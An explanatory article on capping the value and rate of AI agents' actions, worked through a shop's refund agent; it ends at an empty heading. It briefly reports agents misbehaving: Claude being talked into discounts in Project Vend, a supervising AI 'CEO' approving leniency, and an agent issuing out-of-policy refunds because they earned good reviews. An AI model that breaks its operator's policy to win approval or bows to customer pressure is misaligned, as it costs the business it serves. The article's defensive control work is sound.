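# Action limits for autonomous agents: caps on value, rate limits and throttling

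## What an action limit is and what it is for

An AI agent is software, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions in other systems without a person approving each one. Companies let agents issue refunds, pay invoices, reorder stock and delete old files. An action limit is a number, fixed before the agent starts work, that caps the value of a single action, the total value of all actions, or how often the agent may act. Banks and shops have long put such limits on people. They matter more for agents, because an agent that issues one wrong refund can issue thousands before anyone checks.

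An agent that misreads the refund policy doesn't get tired, go to lunch or mention the odd run of claims to a colleague, as a clerk would. It also tends to repeat the mistake, because a model given the same instructions and a similar request usually gives the same answer.

In *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial, the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Staff kept talking the agent into giving them discount codes. When one of them pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were employees, the agent agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Little was at stake, since the shop sold snacks and some tungsten cubes. Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian broadcaster's summary of a CNBC report,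 describes two commercial cases. A drinks maker's system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering production, which resulted in hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. IBM came across a customer-service agent that had begun to approve refunds outside the policy because such refunds earned good reviews, a story that Digital Today, another news outlet, attributes to the IBM executive Suja Viswesan. Both commercial cases are second-hand anecdotes from people whose firms sell IT and security services, and they prove little about how often this happens. The pattern is still plausible, and it is older than language models. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the broker Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour.

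An action limit caps the damage an agent can do during the *time to stop*, the period from its first wrong action until someone halts it. (For a stolen bank card, this is the time from the theft until the bank blocks the card.) The limit does not make the agent's actions correct. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a non-profit that works on software security, lists rate limiting among the measures that will not prevent an agent from doing harm but can reduce how much it does before monitoring detects the problem.

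### The kinds of limit

A **per-transaction cap** is the most that a single action may be worth. It works like a manager's signing authority, where a branch manager may sign for purchases up to $5,000 and anything larger goes to head office. The cap stops a single very large mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, but it doesn't stop thousands of small mistakes that each fall under the limit.

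For those, a business needs a **cumulative cap**, the most that all actions in a period, task or account may be worth together. A bank card's daily limit is a familiar example. The period can be fixed, such as a day that resets at midnight, or rolling, such as the last 24 hours. The crudest cumulative cap is an account balance, since an agent cannot spend more than the account holds. Fireblocks, a company that holds and moves digital assets for businesses, therefore advises customers to keep only a small working balance in the account an agent spends from.

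A cumulative cap works only if the running total is correct when the system checks it. Suppose $100 of the allowance remains and two refunds of $80 arrive together. If the system checks both before it records either, both go through. **Reservation** prevents this. The system deducts an action's estimated value from the remaining allowance before carrying out the action, and restores the amount if the action fails. Hotels do the same when they put a hold on a guest's card at check-in.

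A **rate limit** is the most actions an agent may take in a given time, regardless of their value. A phone that makes its owner wait after several wrong passcodes has one. Because customers arrive in clumps, a rate limit usually comes with a **burst allowance**, the number of actions the agent may take at once before the steady rate applies. Similarly, a full hot-water tank supplies several showers in a row, and after that the hot water comes only as fast as the boiler can heat it.

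When actions come too fast, the system can refuse the excess or delay it, which is called **throttling**. Traffic lights on some motorway slip roads throttle traffic by releasing one car at a time. The Amazon Web Services guidance page *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends throttling for sustained heavy use and a cutoff for a single runaway session. That advice concerns computing bills, but the choice matters at least as much for refunds, because throttling only delays wrong refunds unless somebody catches them before they go out.

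### Hard and soft limits, and who stands behind them

A **hard limit** stops the action, and neither the agent nor its operator can override it on the spot. A cash machine applies a hard limit when it declines a withdrawal. A **soft limit** warns or asks for confirmation, and a person can override it, as when a banking app asks a customer to confirm a first payment to a new recipient. Many systems use both. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway for company use of language models and gives the example of a rule that emails a user at 90% of a monthly allowance and blocks further use at 100%. The gateway turns such rules on by default because, according to the paper, a cap somebody forgot to enable "silently does nothing".

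A hard limit can still be changed. Fireblocks advises companies to require two approvers for any change to an agent's spending rules, which allows changes but prevents hurried ones. Some limits labelled hard also have exceptions. *Spend limits*, the manual of Cobo, another digital-asset firm, describes the per-transaction cap as a hard limit that can be set in dollars. The dollar check needs a market price, and when no price is available for a token, the system skips the check and lets the transfer proceed.

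The **enforcement point** is the place in the system where actions are checked against the limit. It may be the agent's own code, a gateway that all the agent's requests pass through, or the payment provider. For a bank card, it is the bank's computer, so even a forgetful or dishonest cardholder cannot exceed the daily limit.

The **risk owner** is the person who is accountable for losses in a business process and has authority to accept them. In a restaurant, this is the proprietor, who decides how much cash stays in the till overnight and bears the loss if a burglar takes it. In a company, it is seldom the engineer who sets the limit in a configuration file. If nobody has decided who bears the losses from an agent's mistakes, the terms of service may already assign them. *Banks warn customers* (2026), an article on the conservative American news site The Blaze, reports that Wells Fargo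 and Citi hold customers responsible for the mistakes of any agent they let into their accounts. A business can at least name the risk owner beforehand and have that person choose the limits.

### A shop's refund agent

An online shop might let an agent handle refunds. In this invented example, the agent makes 400 refunds a day at an average of $45, for a daily total of $18,000, and makes 60 of them in the busiest hour.

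| | Ordinary trade | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one refund | $45 on average | $250 |
| Value of all refunds in a day | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| Refunds in an hour | 60 at the busiest | 60, with a burst allowance of 20 |

All three are hard limits. The enforcement point is the shop's payment system, which runs separately from the agent. Requests for refunds above $250 go to a member of staff. The risk owner is the head of customer service, whose budget covers the refunds.

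The per-refund cap is more than five times the average, so few refunds should reach it, and the daily cap allows two-thirds more than an ordinary day needs. The hourly limit exactly equals the busiest hour, but the burst allowance adds slack. The payment system keeps a counter that starts at 20, drops by one with each refund and gains one every minute until it is back at 20. At zero, the next refund has to wait for the next minute. After a quiet spell, the agent can make 80 refunds in about an hour, 20 within seconds and 60 over the following hour, which a manager who reads "60 an hour" on a settings page may not expect.

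None of these limits tests whether a refund is correct. A $45 refund to a customer who returned nothing passes all three checks. On a day when the shop recalls a faulty product, the limits will hold up refunds that customers are owed. *APEX* (2026) tests spending rules for agents that pay for online services. The rules cut total spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded. *APEX* attributes the low success rate to deliberate blocking of requests that would have exceeded the budget. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but a budget check blocks useful purchases as readily as wasteful ones.

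### Why the limit belongs outside the model

The shop should write "never refund more than $250" into the agent's instructions, because this discourages the agent from promising customers money that the payment system will refuse. But the instruction is a weak limit. The model receives it as text, along with the customer's complaint and the history of earlier refunds, and all of that text can influence the output. A persistent customer adds text that pushes against the rule, and a history of legitimate refunds may also push against it. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) sets up a refund queue in which one request exceeds the agent's approval limit and lacks a manager's approval. The history before it can include a similar request that did have a manager's approval. The concern is that correct earlier approvals lead the agent to approve a request it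 should not.

An instruction also cannot enforce the daily cap, because an agent handling one conversation does not see what it has refunded in all the others and so cannot know when the $30,000 is nearly gone. Some other system has to keep the count, and that system may as well refuse any refund that would exceed the cap.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) compared the two arrangements directly. Its agents received a refund request above a limit of $500 per refund, and the right response was to pass the case to a person and pay nothing. With the rule only in the prompt, the agents did this in 3 of 60 trials and paid a refund in 54. With the platform checking the amount, no refund above $500 went through. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agents attempted an over-limit refund only once under the platform check. The platform also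 let through nine refunds within the limit where the procedure called for none, since it checked only the amount.

Having a second model supervise the first is only a partial safeguard. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes adding an AI "CEO" to oversee a shop agent. The CEO's stated rules required its approval for all financial decisions and forbade prices under a 50% margin. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two agents being the same underlying model with the same blind spots. Because leniency can take the form of store credit, a shop that caps refunds should count credit towards the same total. In the trial, the shop agent also had no access to a payment interface, so it had to go through a person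 to buy anything, a restriction that did not depend on any model's judgement.

OWASP's security guidance tells developers to put authorisation in the systems that receive the agent's requests and to check every request there. Google's Android Developers guide *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives much the same advice. Fireblocks puts no spending limit in its payment agent's own code. Every real limit is in the company's separate policy rules, which Fireblocks says hold even if an intruder takes over the machine the agent runs on. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the reasoning is sound.

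*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a case in which an agent tried to send a refund to a credit card that the customer had not used for the order. The check compared the destination with the order's payment record, blocked the request before any money moved and returned the reason to the model. The agent explained the rule, and the customer accepted a refund to the original gift card. Because the check compares fields in a record and does not interpret the conversation, a persuasive customer cannot sway it. Checking an amount is even simpler. Such checks are also fast. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured a median of 0.19 milliseconds on the server with 32 agents running at once. Coverage is the harder engineering problem, because a check in the payment system cannot stop money that leaves by another route.

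### Limits on harm and limits on running cost

In this field, "budget" and "spending limit" can each mean a limit on harm or a limit on running cost, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. A limit on harm caps the agent's actions in the world, such as refunds, payments, orders and deletions. A limit on running cost caps what the operator pays to run the agent, chiefly the fee for each call to a language model, which providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill without refunding anybody, and an agent can send a ruinous payment after a single model call that cost a cent.

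Much of the recent evidence concerns running cost. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their operators' budgets. The typical danger is a retry loop, in which the agent repeats a failing step at a few cents a time until the bill reaches thousands of dollars. Khan drew the cases from public bug reports and says they show that the failure recurs, but not how common it is. The limits in this literature are often tiny or irrelevant for a shop. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) tests cutoffs between $0.05 and $0.50. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) allows 400 tool calls (requests to other systems) per task, and the refund agent could issue a whole day's refunds in one task without reaching that limit.

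The mechanisms do carry over. Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, documentation for a gateway that handles model traffic, separates a cap on the number of requests from a cap on total dollars spent in a time window, as the shop does with its refunds. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026), an AWS announcement reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, argues for limiting requests, tokens and connection time together, because a caller can exhaust the service while staying under any one limit. The refund agent has three limits for the same reason.

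The difficulty of knowing the value in advance carries over poorly to refunds. The amount of a refund is known before the shop's system pays it, but nobody knows the exact price of a model call until the model has finished writing. The dollar cutoff in *Persistent Billable State* therefore stops later calls but cannot cap the one that exceeds it. Khan's software reserves an estimated amount before the call, and in its default setting the estimate is four to six times the real cost. Overshoot in experiments of this kind probably exaggerates the trouble a refund cap would have.

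The evidence on running costs is also too reassuring about other kinds of action. The operator pays for an overrun in running costs, whereas a wrong payment sends money to someone else, and Fireblocks warns that its agents' transfers are irreversible. Deletions differ even more from computing costs because they have no price, so a limit on them has to count files or records. It has to count them before the command runs, because a single command can empty a database.

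## How caps and rate limits bound a loss

Refunds have a monetary value, so we can use simple arithmetic to calculate the most a faulty refund agent can cost before somebody stops it. Let *c* be the per-transaction cap, *B* the cumulative cap, *r* the number of actions the rate limit allows per hour, *b* the burst allowance, and *T* the time to stop the agent, in hours.

When the fault begins, the counter behind the rate limit stands at *b* or lower. Over the next *T* hours it gains at most *rT*. Each action takes one off the counter, and the agent can't act when the counter is at zero, so it can act at most *b* + *rT* times. No action is worth more than *c*, which makes the total at most *c*(*b* + *rT*). The cumulative cap separately holds the total to *B*. Both limits apply at once, so the smaller figure is the bound:

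loss ≤ min( *B*, *c*(*b* + *rT*) )

Network engineers have long used the count *b* + *rT* to keep one sender from flooding a line. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a university textbook chapter, contains a proof of this bound for data traffic. Shenker, Partridge and Guerin (1997), in *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service*, an internet standard, require traffic to respect it "over all time periods". This requirement matters for agents too, because a limit that holds only within each clock hour gives a weaker guarantee about a fault that runs from 10:50 into the next hour.

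### What the bound takes for granted

The system has to count every action, including retries and actions still under way. The software in *Bounded Autonomy* adds outstanding liabilities to settled consumption, and an agent can't gain a fresh allowance by retrying, restarting or taking a new name. Some limiters are less strict. Classmethod's *I researched how to introduce rate limiting to a site* describes a Cloudflare limiter set to 10 requests a minute that let through several dozen to about 100.

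The bound holds only if nothing else can spend from the same account. If several agents work in parallel, each with its own limits, the bound is multiplied by the number of agents. Splitting the work among model providers causes a similar problem because, as Khan points out, a cap at one provider cannot enforce a total across several.

The system must also measure values correctly. Here *c* must be the most an action can lose, which may be far more than the price on the order. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examines 26 systems in which language models trade options. In 13 of them the possible loss has no ceiling, because a single call can open a "naked short". In the simplest case, the agent sells the right to buy shares at a fixed price without owning the shares. The sale brings in a small fee, but if the share price soars, the seller must buy the shares at the new price and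 deliver them at the fixed price. A $250 cap on the fee would not limit this loss. Two of the brokers' products require the customer to approve every order, but unlimited losses are still possible in both.

For a refund the worst case is simply the amount paid, which makes it one of the easier actions to cap.

The last of the five numbers, *T*, is the hardest to know. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined the full records of 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch an error in time, but a shop would still be unwise to count on agents to keep *T* short by noticing their own mistakes. The shop should estimate *T* from how fast its own staff and monitoring would react, including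 overnight.

### The refund agent goes wrong

Suppose a fault makes the shop's agent pay every refund at the $250 cap, whatever the customer spent, and attempt five refunds a second. A single conversation with a language model would be slower, but an agent can handle many conversations at once, and a loop in the surrounding software can be much faster.

If the $250 cap is the only limit, the agent makes 36,000 refunds in two hours and the shop loses $9 million. The daily cap of $30,000 stops it after 120 refunds, but those take only 24 seconds. No one will have noticed anything by then, so with the daily cap alone the shop should expect such a fault to cost whatever is left of the cap.

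With the rate limit of 60 an hour and a burst allowance of 20, the first 20 refunds go out within four seconds. The remaining 100 go out at one a minute, which takes 100 minutes. If someone halts the agent after 30 minutes, it has made 20 + 30 = 50 refunds and the loss is $12,500.

| Time to stop | $250 cap only | With the daily cap | With the daily cap and the rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds | $30,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
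| 30 minutes | $2,250,000 | $30,000 | $12,500 |
| 2 hours | $9,000,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The cumulative cap fixes the worst-case loss and the rate limit gives people time to notice a fault, so neither can replace the other. With the rate limit but no daily cap, a fault that ran unnoticed for 60 hours over a weekend would cost $905,000. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard, warns of the opposite problem, that a client may use up most of a long-period quota in a much shorter time. It recommends pairing the long period with a short one, such as 100 requests a minute with 1,000 a day.

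The formula also shows which limit is more useful to lower. Halving the hourly rate to 30 reduces the half-hour loss only from $12,500 to $8,750, because the hourly rate doesn't limit the initial burst. Halving the per-refund cap to $125 reduces the loss to $6,250, and the agent then needs 220 minutes to exhaust the daily cap. The lower cap also sends more legitimate refunds to staff, so the person who chooses the limits has to weigh that extra work against the smaller loss.

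The extra time helps only if an alarm goes off. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a way of coordinating coding agents, recommends graduated limits on their computing costs: a warning at 80% of the limit, throttling at 90% and a halt at 100%. For the refund agent, a warning at 80% of the daily cap would come at $24,000, which the fault reaches after 76 minutes. An alert on refused refunds could go off in the first minute, because the agent is attempting 300 refunds a minute and the payment system is paying only one.

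Legitimate refunds draw on the same daily cap. If the shop has already paid out $15,000 when the fault begins at 4 p.m., the fault can pay out only another $15,000, which takes 40 minutes. The loss is smaller, but the shop can't refund anybody from 4:40 p.m. until midnight. While the fault is running, honest customers also compete with 300 bad requests a minute for a single place.

### Counting the actions

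"Sixty refunds an hour" can mean quite different things, depending on how the software counts.

The simplest method is a **fixed window**. The system counts refunds from the start of each hour, refuses the 61st, and resets the count to zero on the hour. An agent that has made no refunds that hour can therefore make 60 just before eleven o'clock and 60 just after. The faulty agent would make those 120 refunds in 24 seconds and pay out $30,000. That is the whole daily cap, so the hourly limit would not have delayed the loss at all. The documentation for the gateway software Apache APISIX calls this doubling a well-known problem, but says fixed windows are still widely used because they are simple and need few resources. *Rate Limiting Strategies*, the manual for the open-source library limits, describes a version in which the window opens with the first request instead of on the hour. This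 hardly helps, because an agent can make one refund to open the window, 59 just before it closes and 60 just after, so 119 refunds still go out within seconds.

A **sliding window** looks back over the previous 60 minutes each time a request arrives. In the exact version, the system stores the time of every refund and counts those less than an hour old, so the agent never makes more than 60 in any hour. But it can make all 60 at once, then another 60 an hour later, when the first batch drops out of the count. Tony Finch, on his blog dotat.at (2026), objects to sliding windows partly for this reason and partly because logging every request takes a lot of resources. That is a real burden for a company like Cloudflare, which counts billions of web requests a day, but a shop with 60 refunds an hour already keeps a record of each one.

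Cloudflare avoided keeping a log of requests by estimating the rate. Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, describes a method that stores only two totals, one for the current period and one for the previous period, and assumes that the earlier requests arrived evenly. In his example, the limit is 50 requests a minute, and a client made 42 in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of this one. Three quarters of the previous minute still lies within the last 60 seconds, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit. In an analysis of 400 million requests, the method wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of them.

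That is an excellent result for web traffic, but it is an average over ordinary clients, and a faulty agent may not space its actions evenly. Suppose the agent makes 60 refunds in the last seconds before eleven. After eleven, the method counts those refunds as if they were gradually leaving the window, so it allows about one more each minute. By just before noon, the agent has made nearly 120 refunds in under 60 minutes.

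The counter in the shop's payment system is a **token bucket**. The name comes from picturing each permitted action as a token that falls into a bucket, which spills over once it is full. In outline, the program is short:

```
capacity = 20        # burst allowance
rate = 1             # tokens per minute
tokens = capacity
last = now()         # time in minutes

for each refund request:
    t = now()
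    tokens = min(capacity, tokens + rate * (t - last))
    last = t
    if tokens >= 1:
        tokens = tokens - 1
        pay the refund
    else:
        refuse it, queue it or pass it to staff
```

The program has to check for a token and deduct it in one step, as it does when reserving money. It doesn't need to run a timer between requests, because it calculates how many tokens to add from the time elapsed. The agent can issue at most 80 refunds in any 60-minute period. Tokens beyond the bucket's capacity are discarded, so the agent can't save up hundreds of refunds during a quiet night and issue them in the morning.

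In a **leaky bucket**, each action adds water to a bucket with a hole in it, and the system refuses any action that would make the bucket overflow. The textbook chapter shows that this is equivalent to a token bucket. Another variant, the Generic Cell Rate Algorithm, stores only a single time for each client, and Finch prefers it because it needs less memory and simpler code. People also use "leaky bucket" to mean a queue that releases actions one by one at a steady pace, with no bursts, so anyone who finds the term on a settings page should check which meaning applies.

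The differences are large in the first half-minute, which is when a fast fault causes its damage. The table shows the worst case for a limit of 60 actions an hour with no daily cap, when a faulty agent attempts five actions a second. The figures for the estimate and the queue are approximate.

| Method | Refunds in the first half-minute | Refunds in any hour | Loss in half an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
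| Fixed window | 120 | 120 | $30,000 |
| Sliding window, exact | 60 | 60 | $15,000 |
| Sliding window, estimated | 60 | nearly 120 | $22,500 |
| Token bucket, burst of 20 | 20 | 80 | $12,500 |
| Queue with steady release | 1 | 60 | $7,500 |

The exact sliding window has a lower hourly maximum than the token bucket but allows a larger loss in the first half-hour. The token bucket is usually the better choice for limiting harm, though Desgats complains that its two settings, the average rate and the burst, are not always easy to tune.

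A token bucket can also count money. Networks often use one token per byte, so a large packet takes more of the allowance than a small one, and the shop could use one token per dollar. Its refunds ordinarily average $45, so 20 are worth $900 and 60 are worth $2,700. A bucket that holds $900 and fills at $2,700 an hour would let ordinary refunds through at almost the same pace as before. But the faulty agent would need 250 tokens for each refund, so in half an hour it could pay out at most $2,250 instead of $12,500. A run of legitimate but large refunds would also have to wait.

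The reset problem applies to the daily cap as well. If the cap resets at midnight, a faulty agent can spend $30,000 before midnight and $30,000 after it. With no rate limit, it could spend the whole $60,000 in 48 seconds. With the token bucket, this takes 3 hours and 40 minutes, from 10.20 pm to 2 am. The formula must therefore multiply *B* by the number of calendar days the fault touches. A fault that starts at 6 pm on Friday and ends at 9 am on Monday touches four days and can cost $120,000. A rolling 24-hour cap would limit the loss from the same fault to $90,000. Both losses are several times the daily cap, so a shop that leaves its agent unattended at weekends could add a weekly cap.

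### Refusing, queuing and slowing

The textbook chapter lists three treatments for a packet that exceeds the limit: drop it, delay it, or mark it and send it on with lower priority. For a refund request over the limit, the equivalents are to refuse it, queue it, or pass it to a member of staff.

Refusing excess requests is easy to build and leaves nothing waiting in the payment system. A queue works better for customers on a busy day, since everybody gets paid eventually, but during a fault it fills with bad refunds. After half an hour the faulty agent has made 9,000 requests, of which 50 have been paid and 8,950 are waiting. If someone then switches off the agent but forgets the queue, the payment system will keep paying a wrong refund every minute until it reaches the daily cap, then start again after midnight. The bound assumes that *T* ends when the payments end, so whoever stops the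 agent must also be able to freeze the queue. However, queued money hasn't left yet, so a person who checks the queue in time can delete the whole batch, which is better than asking thousands of customers to send the money back.

A system can also slow the agent itself by making it wait before its next attempt. AWS recommends slowing an agent progressively as its computing budget runs down, so that it keeps working at a lower pace instead of stopping abruptly. Whether this reduces the number of requests depends on where they come from. Brooker (2022), writing about ordinary computer clients, explains that waiting between retries relieves a long overload only when there are few clients and each finishes one job before starting the next. Otherwise new jobs keep arriving, and the wait "just defers work to a future time". Waiting slows an agent that works through a list of old orders one by one,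 but not one that answers customers, because the customers keep writing.

Many programs also retry refused or failed requests automatically, and a language-model agent can decide to retry on its own. Retrying is sensible after a brief network failure, but it makes an overload worse, and layers of software multiply the effect. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a request that passes through five layers, each of which tries three times, so that the database at the bottom receives 3⁵ = 243 times the load.

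A more expensive error can occur when the payment system pays a refund but the confirmation is lost. The agent sees a failure and tries again, and the customer receives the money twice. AWS advises that operations with side effects aren't safe to retry unless they are *idempotent*, meaning that repeating the request has no further effect. In practice, each refund request carries an identifier, and the payment system pays only once per identifier. The shop should derive the identifier from the order and the returned item, because an agent may word its second attempt differently from its first. After a lost reply, the system also shouldn't restore the reserved amount until it has confirmed that no money went out.

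Polli and colleagues warn that if a quota resets at six in the evening, all the clients it held back are likely to return at exactly six. The usual remedy is to spread the requests out with *jitter*, a random extra delay. This helps an overloaded server, but it doesn't correct an agent that is issuing wrong refunds. If the shop's daily cap blocks the faulty agent at half past three and the agent keeps a list of the failed refunds, it will try them again after midnight, in whatever order the random delays produce. When a daily cap trips, the agent should therefore stay stopped until a person has found out why.

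Standard retry software does little to limit losses from an agent's mistakes. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a token-bucket quota that loses tokens with each retry and regains them when requests succeed. A wrong refund that goes through counts as a success, so it doesn't drain the quota.

A refusal is more useful when it includes the reason, because the agent's next step depends on it. The draft by Polli and colleagues includes standard messages for a client that has exceeded a quota, with the name of the quota, and for a client whose requests look abnormal. If the hourly limit blocks a refund, the agent can reasonably wait a few minutes and try again. A refund above $250 will never pass, so the agent should send it straight to staff.

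The pseudocode above does not count refused attempts against the allowance, so an agent that tries 300 times a minute still gets its one refund a minute. Finch describes a stricter version that counts refused attempts and blocks the client completely until it slows to the permitted rate. Under that version, the faulty agent would make its first 20 refunds, keep retrying, and get no more, so the loss would be $5,000 however long the fault lasted. The strict version would also lock out a healthy agent that retried too quickly on a busy afternoon, so it only suits a shop whose agent waits properly after a refusal.

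### Why wrong actions come in runs

The calculation assumes that every refund during the fault is wrong and as large as possible. This seems too pessimistic if tests show that only 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong. With 400 refunds a day at $45, the shop would then expect four wrong ones, worth $180, rather than a $30,000 loss.

The largest loss in a day depends on how an agent's errors are spread. Suppose two agents each handle 400 refunds a day. One makes about four scattered mistakes every day. The other works perfectly for 99 days, then gets all 400 refunds wrong on the hundredth because somebody changed the returns policy. Both have a 1% error rate, and their errors cost an average of $180 a day, but the second agent's errors cost $18,000 in a single day.

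Statisticians express the difference with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they all occur together. For *n* refunds with error rate *p*, the variance of the number of wrong refunds is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. With 400 refunds a day and a 1% error rate, the average is four wrong refunds a day whatever the correlation. The standard deviation is about 2 if errors are independent, about 13 if the correlation is 0.1, and about 40 if it is 1. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says that in testing, when errors depend on each other, the average may still be usable, but the estimated uncertainty is too small.

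Copies of an agent built on a language model are likely to make correlated errors, since they share the same model and instructions. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) study errors that a model repeats when it is randomly sampled several times on the same question. Checking whether the model's answers agree won't reveal these errors.

*DeepEdu-F* (2026) provides some evidence that an agent can repeat similar failures. In a run of 500 tasks, the agent failed 142, and 115 of those failures resembled at least one later failure, even though the agent was supposed to learn from its mistakes. Seventeen resembled at least twenty later ones. The researchers used a language model to compare written descriptions of the errors and chose a cutoff for resemblance, so the exact counts of similar failures don't mean much. One would expect the same weakness to recur like this.

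However, the military testing paper also cites studies in which language models' repeated runs varied substantially, even under settings that users expect to give identical results. A real fault will probably produce a mixture of right and wrong refunds of various sizes, in which case the loss will be below the bound. The bound still holds without the shop having to estimate a correlation that it has no good way of measuring.

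Adding a second model as a checker reduces errors by less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes having several agents vote on each step, gives a formula for how correlated errors affect the vote. If each agent errs with probability *p* and the vote would fail with probability *P* were the errors independent, then with correlation ρ it fails with a probability of up to (1 − ρ)*P* + ρ*p*. For agents that err 5% of the time and a vote that would fail about three times in a million with independent errors, a correlation of 0.1 can raise the failure rate to about 0.5%, more than a thousand times higher. The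 formula is crude because it treats errors as either completely shared or completely independent, but adding voters can't remove the shared errors.

None of this changes how a cap bounds a loss. However, a cap doesn't prevent scattered small errors that stay well below it.

### Actions that can be undone

The bound so far counts a refund as lost once the payment system approves it, which overstates the loss if the shop can still cancel the refund. Suppose the payment system holds every approved refund for *D* hours before sending the money, and that stopping the agent also cancels every refund on hold. If someone stops the agent at time *T*, only the refunds approved before *T* − *D* have been paid. The rate-limit part of the bound becomes *c*(*b* + *r*(*T* − *D*)) when *T* is longer than *D*, and zero when it is shorter. With a one-hour hold, a fault that someone stops after 30 minutes costs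 nothing, and one that runs for 90 minutes costs $12,500, the same as a 30-minute fault with no hold. Customers who already wait days for a card refund will hardly notice another hour, so a hold may be the cheapest protection available to the shop.

The daily cap should still count refunds on approval. If it counted them only when the money left, a fault could put thousands of approved refunds into the hold before any counted toward the cap.

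Resetting an agent often doesn't undo the effects of its actions in the world. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. If a shop restores its agent to this morning's configuration, the agent works again, but the refunds it issued are still in customers' accounts.

This suggests separating actions by how easily the shop can reverse them. The shop can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, but it can't easily recover a refund to a card. Both should count towards the $30,000, but the shop could set an additional, lower cap on card refunds alone and apply the hold before issuing them.

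If cancelling a refund automatically restores the agent's allowance, an agent stuck in a loop of issuing and cancelling refunds never reaches the daily cap. Worse, a cancellation can fail, and then the money has gone while the counter shows that it hasn't. *Bounded Autonomy*, which deals with computing budgets, returns unused credit only after the host system has verified or formally settled the matter. The shop can likewise restore the amount once its bank confirms that the money is back. Even then, it shouldn't return the rate-limit token, because the agent did act, and somebody should investigate a burst of refunds and cancellations.

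## Experiments on whether a limit holds

The loss bound assumes that when the payment system approves a refund, it has an accurate total of what the agent has already paid out. Four papers from 2026 test what happens when it doesn't, and show that even a well-chosen limit can fail completely if the system reads the total too late or the total is incomplete.

All four are preprints, though a workshop has accepted one, and in each the authors test their own tool. A perfect score for that tool is therefore weak evidence. The failures of the simpler methods are more informative, because most of them follow from arithmetic that anyone can check.

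### Checking after the money has gone

Khan compared six ways of limiting an agent's computing bill. In each run, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 kept retrying a failing step under a cap of $0.02. Five of the methods exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs. The sixth, Khan's own software, never exceeded it. This software reserves an estimated cost before each call to the model.

The comparison somewhat favors reservation, because three of the five losing methods don't measure money. They are step limits in the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which stop an agent after a set number of steps. Khan included them because developers use them as if they were spending limits. The other two methods tracked dollars. They were the budget feature of LiteLLM, a gateway for model traffic, and a small cost guard that Khan wrote to represent tools of that type. Both add up the cost after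 each call returns and refuse the next call once the total has passed the cap, so they let through the call that exceeds it.

Khan set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so the 30 runs of each method were nearly identical. Khan acknowledges that they amount to about one observation per method. Another 160 runs at four temperatures are better evidence. In those, the reservation software never exceeded the cap and never refused a call that it should have allowed.

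In a related test, Khan measured how far each method went over a cap of $0.0054, running each one ten times with each of three models. The table gives average spending as a percentage of the cap.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | no run finished |
| LangGraph, limit of 20 | 118% | 881% | 606% |
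| LiteLLM, checks cost after each call | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's software, reserves before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

The same four turns in AutoGen cost 28 times as much with Claude Haiku as with GPT-4o mini. A cap on the number of actions limits the total money spent or refunded only if something else limits the amount per action, as the shop's $250 cap does for refunds. In CrewAI, Llama produced malformed requests, and every run crashed before the action counter could stop it.

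Khan's software achieved its seemingly ideal 0% by refusing every call to that model. A cap far below the price of a single action stops the agent from working at all.

The small cap also makes checking afterwards look worse than it would in the shop. For LiteLLM to reach 168%, the last call alone must have cost more than two thirds of the cap. The shop's largest refund is less than 1% of its daily cap, so if its payment system checked only whether the total had already reached $30,000, a single agent could pay out at most $30,250. An agent that pays supplier invoices of up to $50,000 under a daily cap of $100,000 could exceed its cap by much more, spending almost $150,000.

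Reserving beforehand works only if the estimate is high enough. Khan's rougher Python version of the reservation software underestimated the cost of calls involving tools. With Claude Haiku, spending reached 168% of the cap, no better than checking afterwards.

A business with one agent doesn't need special software to enforce a cap. A four-line Python counter using the same estimates as Khan's package stayed within the cap in all 30 runs.

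### Several agents and one allowance

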